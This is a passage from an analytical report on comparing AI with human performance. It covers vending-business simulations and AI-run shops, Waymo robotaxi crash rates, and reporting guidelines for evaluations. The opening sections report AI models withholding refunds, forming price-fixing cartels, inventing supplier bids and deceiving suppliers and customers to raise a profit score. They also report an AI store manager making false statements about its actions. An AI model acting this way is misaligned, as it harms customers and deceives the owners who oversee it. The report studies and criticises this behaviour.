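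All this counts as good management when the score is the final balance. Suppose an honest manager ends the year with $7,800 and a dishonest one ends with $8,000 after withholding 100 refunds of $4 each. The dishonest manager scores $200 higher, but would have scored $200 lower, at $7,600, after paying the refunds. The dishonest manager is better only if each unpaid refund does less than $2 of harm, and the customer alone has lost $4. A cartel raises the score in the same way, because the extra money customers pay is counted as income and their loss is not subtracted. Like the medical bills in the care programme, the balance is a proxy, and the models found ways to raise it that the owner of a real business would not want.

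However, misconduct doesn't always lead to higher profits. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which sometimes accepted such offers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never did. GPT-5.5 made more money than Fable 5 and colluded less, so choosing between them doesn't require weighing profit against the harm of collusion. dataqbs (2026), summarising an interview with Andon Labs' founders, says that GPT-5.5 also used clean tactics to beat Claude Opus 4.7, which had deceived suppliers and customers.

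Choosing between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 requires deciding how much weight to give earnings and how much to give conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and showed none of their deception, but also earned less. It therefore ranks below Opus 4.7 on a leaderboard that counts only money.

Some press coverage of Opus 5 mixes up results from different settings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that the model made its record $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, ignoring complaints and breaking agreements with rival agents. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also gives that figure for the competition. But TechFeed explains that Opus 5 earned the $11,182 when running alone, with no rivals to make agreements with. In the Arena,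 it made about $7,000 and came second to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400. GPT-5.6 Sol also dealt unfairly, proposing a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercutting it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". This is compatible with the vending results, because earlier Claude models had behaved similarly.

### Would people do the same?

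Defenders of the models can reply that human managers also exploit badly set targets. A salesperson paid per contract, for example, may mislead customers to get signatures. People also behave differently in games, and few who play a property board game worry about the imaginary tenants. Similarly, lying to an imaginary supplier may be good play if someone has told the player to do whatever it takes in a simulated market.

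Vending-Bench does not prove that AI managers are less honest than human ones. Its published human baseline is one person in the first version, which had no refund demands, so there is no human rate of misconduct for comparison. The models' reasoning also sometimes included the claim that nobody would be hurt. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and it might have acted differently if its reasoning had treated them as real.

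However, the reply does not support the claim that AI manages better. If both people and models can raise the score by cheating, a higher score may reflect only a greater willingness to cheat. Human managers also work under constraints that the game leaves out, such as the risk of prosecution or a ruined reputation. A dishonest manager usually harms the customers of one company, but thousands of businesses might use the same dishonest model. Anthropic has raised a related worry that shops run by similar models could go wrong at the same time for the same reasons.

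In a better test, people and models would play under identical instructions, once with the current wording and once with an added rule to obey the law and pay what they owe. If the models kept their lead with the added rule, it would be much harder to dismiss that lead as cheating.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real version of the vending business. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

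The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. After someone asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

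For a while the AI directed payments to an account that didn't exist. On 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, based on what one would expect of a human manager. No person ran a matching shop, so there was no measured human baseline. A competent manager would very likely have accepted $100 for something that cost $15, but a person might also have lost money on a fridge that competed with free drinks.

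Later that year, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report under the same title, described a much better business. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 had replaced the older model, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, though that doesn't show how much the business earned. Anthropic joked that the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

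The newer models probably helped, but so much else changed that nobody can say by how much. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could browse suppliers' websites. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Many customers had also grown tired of haggling.

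Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, whose results show why a single measure of discipline can mislead. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item, rather than part of it as a discount does. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of Cash.

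The agents remained easy to fool. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, the reporters talked it into giving away stock, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The reporters were trying to break the system, so the loss probably overstates what it would lose with ordinary customers.

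### A shop on the high street

In April 2026 Andon Labs followed with a larger project, Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by an AI called Luna. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its reasoning and a Google model for its voice. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

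Luna found and hired staff, but its choice of stock puzzled visitors. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna also made false statements about its actions and monitored employees. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done so earlier, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

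By September the shop was losing money fast, and a local reporter who visited found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This is poor evidence that a person would have done better, because many new shops lose money in their first months. The store's lead also said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that they weren't pushing sales and wanted to see what went right and wrong, which makes the shop's accounts a less reliable guide to Luna's ability.

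Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by Google's Gemini, received opposite headlines within a few days in May 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented it as a success. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that it had taken $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. The café had been open for about a month, and it could have been busy while still running out of money. Some of the spending was on one-off set-up costs, but some went on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

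### What a simulation can establish

Claude's results in simulated and real businesses look very different, though the models and conditions varied too.

| Setting | Claude model | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, early 2025 | 3.5 Sonnet | $500 became $2,218, including stock |
| Office shop, spring 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Office shops, later in 2025 | Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks |
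| Vending-Bench 2, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | $500 became $8,017 |
| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 at opening | Losing money in September |
| Vending-Bench 2, July 2026 | Opus 5 | $500 became $11,182 |

The early simulation missed the office shop's biggest problem, which was Claude's generosity to customers. Its simulated customers were a formula that turned prices into sales, so they couldn't plead for a discount or ask for a tungsten cube. The second version added refund demands, but the models were too harsh in it. Anyone who had seen only the simulated results would have prepared for the wrong kind of mistake, because Claude withheld $3.50 from a simulated customer but gave real ones free snacks. Anthropic attributes the generosity to training that made the models want to be helpful. The harsher behaviour came from later models that were given a more ruthless instruction,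 and they may also have been harsher because they knew the customers weren't real.

A simulation is better than a real shop for comparing models. Every model faces the same market, and researchers can repeat the simulated year as many times as their budget allows. They can't rerun a real shop's year, and its customers change over time. A simulation can also show that a model is capable of harmful behaviour, such as inventing a rival's quote, before it harms anyone. It can't show how much money the model would make in a real shop, because the designers or another AI made up the customers.

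Real sales figures can also mislead. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in sales from seven office vending machines, but selling metal cubes below cost would raise that total while reducing profit. The agents also relied on people to stock shelves and get them out of bad deals, and a fair account would include the cost of that time.

*Vending-Bench*, a conference talk (Petersson, 2026), describes turning the histories of real shops into repeatable tests. This should make the situations more realistic, but it has the same problem the sepsis researchers had with hospital records. If a new model quotes a different price from the one Claudius quoted, we can't tell from the history whether the customer would have paid it. An owner with a few dozen vending machines could compare AI and human managers directly by assigning the machines to them at random, with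 the same budget and paid help, and counting unpaid refunds as debts at the end of the year.

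## Driving: crash rates of automated cars and human drivers

Few shops are run by AI, and none has had a matching human-run shop for comparison. Driving offers far more evidence, because people drive billions of miles a year on the same streets as automated cars and the police record many of their crashes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, these cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas. By the company's count, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Estimating how often people would have crashed is the hard part of this comparison, since Waymo's own crashes are fairly easy to count.

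### What Waymo reports

The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. They derived the human rates from police reports and state mileage records. Waymo now applies the method to its newer miles and publishes the data. Its figures to June 2026 imply these counts:

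| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

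The ranges account for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in estimating the human rate, which is treated as exact. The table includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo does better in every row, which is close to dominance on crashes, because we can rank Waymo and human drivers without weighing a broken wrist against a death.

Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The Waymo car is probably the one in front in most rear-end crashes, where even a very good driver can do little to prevent them.

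### Building the human rate

Waymo starts with police reports and mileage from the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because people crash more often per mile in dense parts of a city.

The human crash rate must count every vehicle in a crash to be comparable with Waymo's, because Waymo counts one crash for each of its own cars involved. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles. Dividing human crashes by human miles would therefore make people look almost twice as safe as they are. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles.

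The match on time is weaker because the mileage records are annual averages, which don't let Waymo adjust for the hour of the day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then than people do, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, also estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo has to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury. To make the two rates comparable, Waymo raises the human injury rate by dividing it by 0.68.

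Much of Waymo's best-known number, 841, comes from this correction. Of the 1,024 injury crashes expected with human drivers, police would have recorded about 696 (1,024 × 0.68). With the correction, Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected with human drivers (1,024 − 183), a reduction of 82%. Without it, Waymo had 513 fewer (696 − 183), a reduction of 74%. In September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That is too confident for an estimate that depends on a national reporting rate, which may not hold in San Francisco or Atlanta. Still, Waymo has fewer crashes with or without the correction, and the airbag comparison, which doesn't use it, also shows an 82% reduction.

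The choice of outcome matters more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles by Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction in injury crashes but only a 55% reduction in crashes reported to the police. Police-reported crashes include many minor bumps, which a person can drive away from without telling anyone but a taxi company with cameras on every car has to record.

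Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), claims were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for injuries than for human drivers. Claims reflect who was responsible as well as how often cars collide, so they may understate the crash rate of a car that other drivers often hit from behind.

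### An independent count

The best check on the company's figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of automated-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This avoided having to guess how many crashes people don't report. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which can make even a scrape costly to repair.

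Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period and had 64 crashes that met this test, including doubtful ones. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The descriptions also show what happens if an evaluator skips this step:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human rate of 4.06 |
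|---|---|---|---|
| All reported, on public roads | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable or doubtful | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row's comparison, which uses the raw federal data, is wrong because it counts every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the reported crashes of human drivers. The other rows depend on subjective judgements about which crashes were reportable. However, Waymo would be only as safe as human drivers if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 140 of the 308 crashes they left out. They also found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they rejected and 68% of those they accepted as clearly reportable, which suggests that their classification was roughly right.

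The results for individual cities are less stable. Teoh and colleagues found crash rates lower than those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The rate in Austin was 3% higher, but this is based on only two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

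San Francisco has the smallest reduction in crashes of the three larger samples in the IIHS study, but the largest in Waymo's figures, where injury crashes fall by 90%. The two studies compare the robotaxis with very different human crash rates. Waymo's human rate for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.56 without the reporting correction, while Teoh and colleagues' rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, whereas Waymo's is weighted towards the busy streets its taxis use. Waymo's approach suits the question better because suburban drivers face fewer hazards per mile. It also requires more modelling, so it is reassuring that the simpler IIHS method also finds that the robotaxis crash less often.

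The IIHS study relies on Waymo for crash descriptions and for mileage, which no national rule requires companies to publish. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates have called Waymo's data incomplete. A rival company, Cruise, owned by General Motors, has failed to report a crash fully before. It took its driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and later reached a settlement with NHTSA over its incomplete reporting of that crash.

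Cruise's record is also a reason not to extend Waymo's results to other companies. In an early comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles in the same study. They were involved in none, but the chance of that at the human rate would still have been e^−1.1, or about 33%.

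At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had none, that would be strong evidence that its cars are less deadly, since the chance of that would be only about 0.25% if they were as deadly as human drivers. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or worse, but its summary doesn't say how many were fatal. One fatal crash would still be significantly below six by the usual 95% standard. Two or three would not, because cars as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo doesn't count possible serious crashes until it can get the police report.

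The newer mileage therefore makes it unlikely that Waymo's cars are much deadlier than human drivers, but it can't yet show how much safer they are. If their true rate were half the human rate, Waymo would typically need more than 700 million miles to show a significant difference.

In the meantime, researchers can use the large drop in serious injuries as evidence, because serious and fatal crashes have many of the same causes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the company's own simulator, and the test covers only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

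### Roads, weather and help from people

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and the human crash rate used for comparison is adjusted for only some of the resulting differences. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from both sides of their comparison because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's current figures also cover only surface streets because its cars have driven few freeway miles so far.

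None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures are weak evidence of how the cars would handle a Minneapolis winter. Waymo can also stop driving when conditions get bad. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) carries a headline about Waymo suspending service in Atlanta because its robotaxis had trouble with floods. If people keep driving through a flood while the robotaxis stay parked, the human crash rate includes some dangerous miles that Waymo's does not. Suspending service may be the right decision, but passengers then have to find another way home.

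In confusing situations, a Waymo car can request information from a remote worker, so the crash rate describes the software together with its support staff. A city deciding whether to allow the service needs that combined rate, but it is less direct evidence that the software alone makes better decisions than a driver. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows industry best practice. Teoh and colleagues want federal crash reports to distinguish advice to a car from remote control of it, which the current reports don't do.

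Robotaxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with someone inside. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74%. Airbags can deploy even in an empty car, which is another reason to trust the airbag figures.

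Society benefits when fewer people are exposed to crashes, but robotaxis could cancel this benefit by adding traffic. At Waymo's current injury rate, the number of injury crashes would rise if each mile of human driving were replaced by more than about 5.6 robotaxi miles.

### Average drivers and careful ones

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that this makes it far too low a standard for automated cars. A sober, attentive passenger might reasonably ask whether a robotaxi is safer than their own driving.

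Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. If a robotaxi replaces a typical mile of driving, the average human driver is the right baseline, because that average includes the drunk and distracted drivers it would replace. If it mostly replaces careful drivers, such as professional ones, the benefit is smaller.

Nobody has a good crash rate for careful drivers, since mileage records don't show who was sober or paying attention. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per mile is 18% of the average for human drivers, so careful drivers would have to be that far below the average to match it. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower. Being careful reduces crashes less than one might expect, because other people's mistakes cause some of a careful driver's crashes.

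Waymo has used two stricter benchmarks. The first is a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo uses it in simulated emergencies but can't derive a crash rate from it. The second, used in the insurance study, is people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Against those drivers, the reductions were 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims, each two percentage points lower than against all drivers. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers, but the study doesn't compare Waymo with careful drivers alone.

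### School buses and other failures without a crash

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. If a car breaks this rule without hitting anyone, the violation doesn't count toward the crash rate.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. The Austin school district later documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, according to Michigan Public (2025), the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025).

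Waymo updated its software on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, but that the district had told NHTSA about five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made updates. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better", and the company filed a formal recall in December. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its arm was out.

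In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Opening a review does not establish that the fix failed, and the number of incidents could have grown partly because Waymo was driving more. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports Waymo's response that it has had no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but citations miss any violation that nobody saw or recorded.

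People pass stopped school buses too, so the incidents alone don't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers. The low crash rate doesn't support the company's claim to be better at this task either. A fair comparison would require counting how often Waymo's cars and human drivers meet a stopped bus and how often they fail to wait. Cameras on the buses could record both. Even if Waymo's rate were lower, a software fault can repeat the same mistake across thousands of cars, whereas one driver's bad habit affects one car. The company can also correct all its cars at once, if the correction works.

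Crash rates also don't measure how often a car blocks an emergency vehicle. Waymo's figures include collisions with a robotaxi stopped in the road, but not the time an ambulance loses behind one. According to the recall filing, Waymo designed its software to avoid impeding priority vehicles. Fire and ambulance services could test how well that works by logging each delay and whether a person or a computer was driving the car that blocked them.

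## What evaluators should report

Waymo publishes enough data about its miles and crashes for outsiders to recalculate its results with a different human crash rate. Few claims that an AI outperforms people come with that much detail. Readers often can't find out how many people took part, how long they had or what they could look up. These details can change the result. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, giving doctors access to references cut the AI's lead by 14 points by itself. Several groups of researchers have counted what such studies leave out and written checklists of what they should include.

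### What studies leave out

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure how people and AI differ, although developers often call their models "super-human".

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests of how well AI models answer questions about images. Only 49 gave any human result, and 28 of those didn't say how many people had taken part. One report stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

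To test how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues ran an experiment with 153 people and 960 questions from ten test sets. Online participants were right 66.9% of the time when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the lower human score, but only 6 beat the higher one. A developer who published just one of these scores, without the viewing time, could have made either group look like the natural comparison.

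Even with unlimited time, participants did not perform as well as people can. On a test of finding small details in large pictures, Kang and colleagues' participants scored only 61%, while the published human score is about 99%. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and a simpler answer format. However, some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size display, and people who could zoom in would probably have done better.

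Medical researchers had similar problems before language models became common. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of them, the abstract said the AI did at least as well as the doctors. But the median study compared the AI with only four experts, and only six studies tested it in a working clinic. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the studies at high risk of bias. None of the 23 abstracts that called the AI superior mentioned the need for prospective trials, in which researchers plan the comparison before they collect the cases.

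One of the two completed randomised trials in the review tested an AI system for diagnosing childhood cataracts on 350 children at Chinese eye clinics. The system was right 87% of the time, compared with 99% for senior consultants. It had been right 98% of the time in an earlier, non-randomised test, so nobody could have learned about the drop in accuracy from that test alone. The AI took a third as long as the consultants, so a region with few eye specialists might still want it.

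### What the checklists require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model and its test results. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but many of its 28 criteria would suit any comparison with people. A weak human baseline exaggerates a model's relative ability, which overstates the danger in these tests and the model's quality in an advertisement.

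Under STREAM, an evaluator who uses a human baseline must state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. The report must give the participants' scores with a measure of uncertainty and describe any differences between their test and the AI's. It must also state how long they had, how long they took, which tools they could use and what motivated them to do well. An evaluator without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold agreed by an expert panel.

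McCaslin and colleagues draw many of these criteria from Wei and colleagues. They also cite that work for the advice to calculate in advance how many participants a study needs, and for the concern that researchers sometimes shorten the human test to save money, which makes human and AI scores harder to compare.

STREAM also requires evaluators to say which version of the AI they tested, what instructions and tools it had, and how many times they ran it, and to justify the statistic they report. In the invented examples that accompany the standard, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run, while human experts average 62%. The experts are ahead on average, but someone worried about a single dangerous answer might care more about the model's best run. A fair comparison would then need the best expert's score as well.

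*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three leading companies' model reports from spring 2025 with this standard and finds noticeable gaps. The reports were especially weak at providing example questions and describing the conditions under which testers tried to bring out a model's abilities.

Medical guidelines cover the outcome in more detail. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies of models that predict illness or its course. Researchers must define the outcome, explain why they chose it and say whether they assessed it the same way across social groups. That item would have required the developers of the care-management software to justify choosing medical bills as the outcome. Researchers must also explain how they chose any threshold, describe any treatment the patients received and report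 results for important groups separately.

Two other guidelines cover different stages of medical research. STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Its additions include where the data came from, how people labelled them and whether researchers tested the system on outside data (*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*). DECIDE-AI is for early studies in live clinical use and includes safety and human factors, such as how staff use the system (*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*). Researchers must also name the medical condition and the intended user (*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*).

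The main items fall under the objective, the setting and the data as follows:

| | What the evaluator must state | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | What the test measures, and which results would change the conclusion | STREAM |
| | The outcome, the reason for choosing it, and how any threshold was set | TRIPOD+AI |
| **Setting** | The model's version, instructions and tools; the participants' qualifications, time, tools and incentives | STREAM |
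| | The type of care, the number and location of centres, and which patients were eligible | TRIPOD+AI |
| | The medical condition and the intended user | DECIDE-AI |
| **Data** | The number of questions, the source of the answer key, and how far graders agreed | STREAM |
| | How the researchers handled missing data, and results for important groups | TRIPOD+AI |
| | Where the data came from and how people labelled them | STARD-AI |

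Neither STREAM nor TRIPOD+AI requires evaluators to say how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, or at what ratio the ranking of the AI and the humans would reverse. TRIPOD+AI has no item on the human comparison group. STREAM covers that group in detail, but it doesn't require evaluators to say whether participants knew the scoring rule, which Hullman and colleagues consider essential. Neither guideline requires evaluators to list the goals that the score leaves out, such as a judge's concern for a defendant's children. A hospital or court could therefore read a study that satisfies both guidelines and still not know whether the AI or people would serve its purposes better.

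### Reporting across objectives

The simplest remedy is to publish the misses and false alarms of both the AI system and the human decision-makers, together with the break-even ratio. Evaluators can also report the result for a range of loss ratios, as the Dane County study did, using bounds where outcomes are missing.

Medical researchers often use a decision curve for the same purpose, and Collins and colleagues mention it as one way to show whether a model is useful in practice. It starts from how high the risk would have to be before doctors and patients would act, which they may find easier to state than a ratio of harms. This risk, p, is the threshold calculated earlier from the loss ratio ℓ, so ℓ = p/(1 − p). Someone who would accept a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 20% has a loss ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

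Let TP be the number of cases in which a decision-maker correctly acts, FP the number of false alarms and n the total number of cases. The net benefit is

TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

In the opening example, the human acts correctly in 60 of 1,000 cases and raises 100 false alarms, while the first AI acts correctly in 75 and raises 160. At p = 0.2, the human's net benefit is 0.060 − 0.100 × 0.25 = 0.035, and the AI's is 0.075 − 0.160 × 0.25 = 0.035. They tie because 0.25 is the break-even ratio. A net benefit of 0.035 is worth as much as acting correctly in 35 of 1,000 cases with no false alarms.

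Net benefit always ranks decision-makers in the same order as the average loss, since it equals the share of cases that need action minus that loss (0.100 − 0.065 in the example). Its advantage is that it has a natural zero, which is the score for never acting at all. A decision curve plots net benefit for each value of p and normally includes two crude policies for comparison, acting on nobody and acting on everybody. These are the values for the opening example:

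| Risk at which one would act (p) | Loss ratio ℓ | Human | First AI | Second AI | Act on everybody | Act on nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.058 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.053 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.036 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.040 | −0.085 | −0.015 | −0.800 | 0 |

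At p = 50%, where misses and false alarms count equally, the human and both AIs have a negative net benefit. A buyer who thinks the two errors are equally bad should therefore use none of them, even though the second AI dominates the human. At p = 2%, acting on everybody is best, because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that it isn't worth trying to tell the cases apart.

The table keeps each AI at a single threshold. If a system produces calibrated probabilities, the evaluator should instead set its threshold to p at each point on the curve and recount the errors. To give people the same chance to adjust, a study would have to tell them p and retest them at each value. Comparing an adjustable AI with people who answered only once favors the AI, and the evaluator should report this.

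Readers also need the error rates and the share of cases that needed action, so that they can redo the calculation for their own patients. If s is that share, the break-even ratio between the human and the first AI is

(s × 0.15) ÷ ((1 − s) × 0.067),

where 0.15 is the AI's gain in the proportion of needy cases it catches and 0.067 is the rise in the proportion of other cases it wrongly flags. With s = 10%, the ratio is 0.25. In the studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, the median test set with a yes-or-no outcome had the condition in 44% of cases. At that share the ratio would be about 1.8. In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, it would be about 0.02, and the AI would be better only if a miss were at least 44 times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, which they may not if the screening programme finds milder disease.

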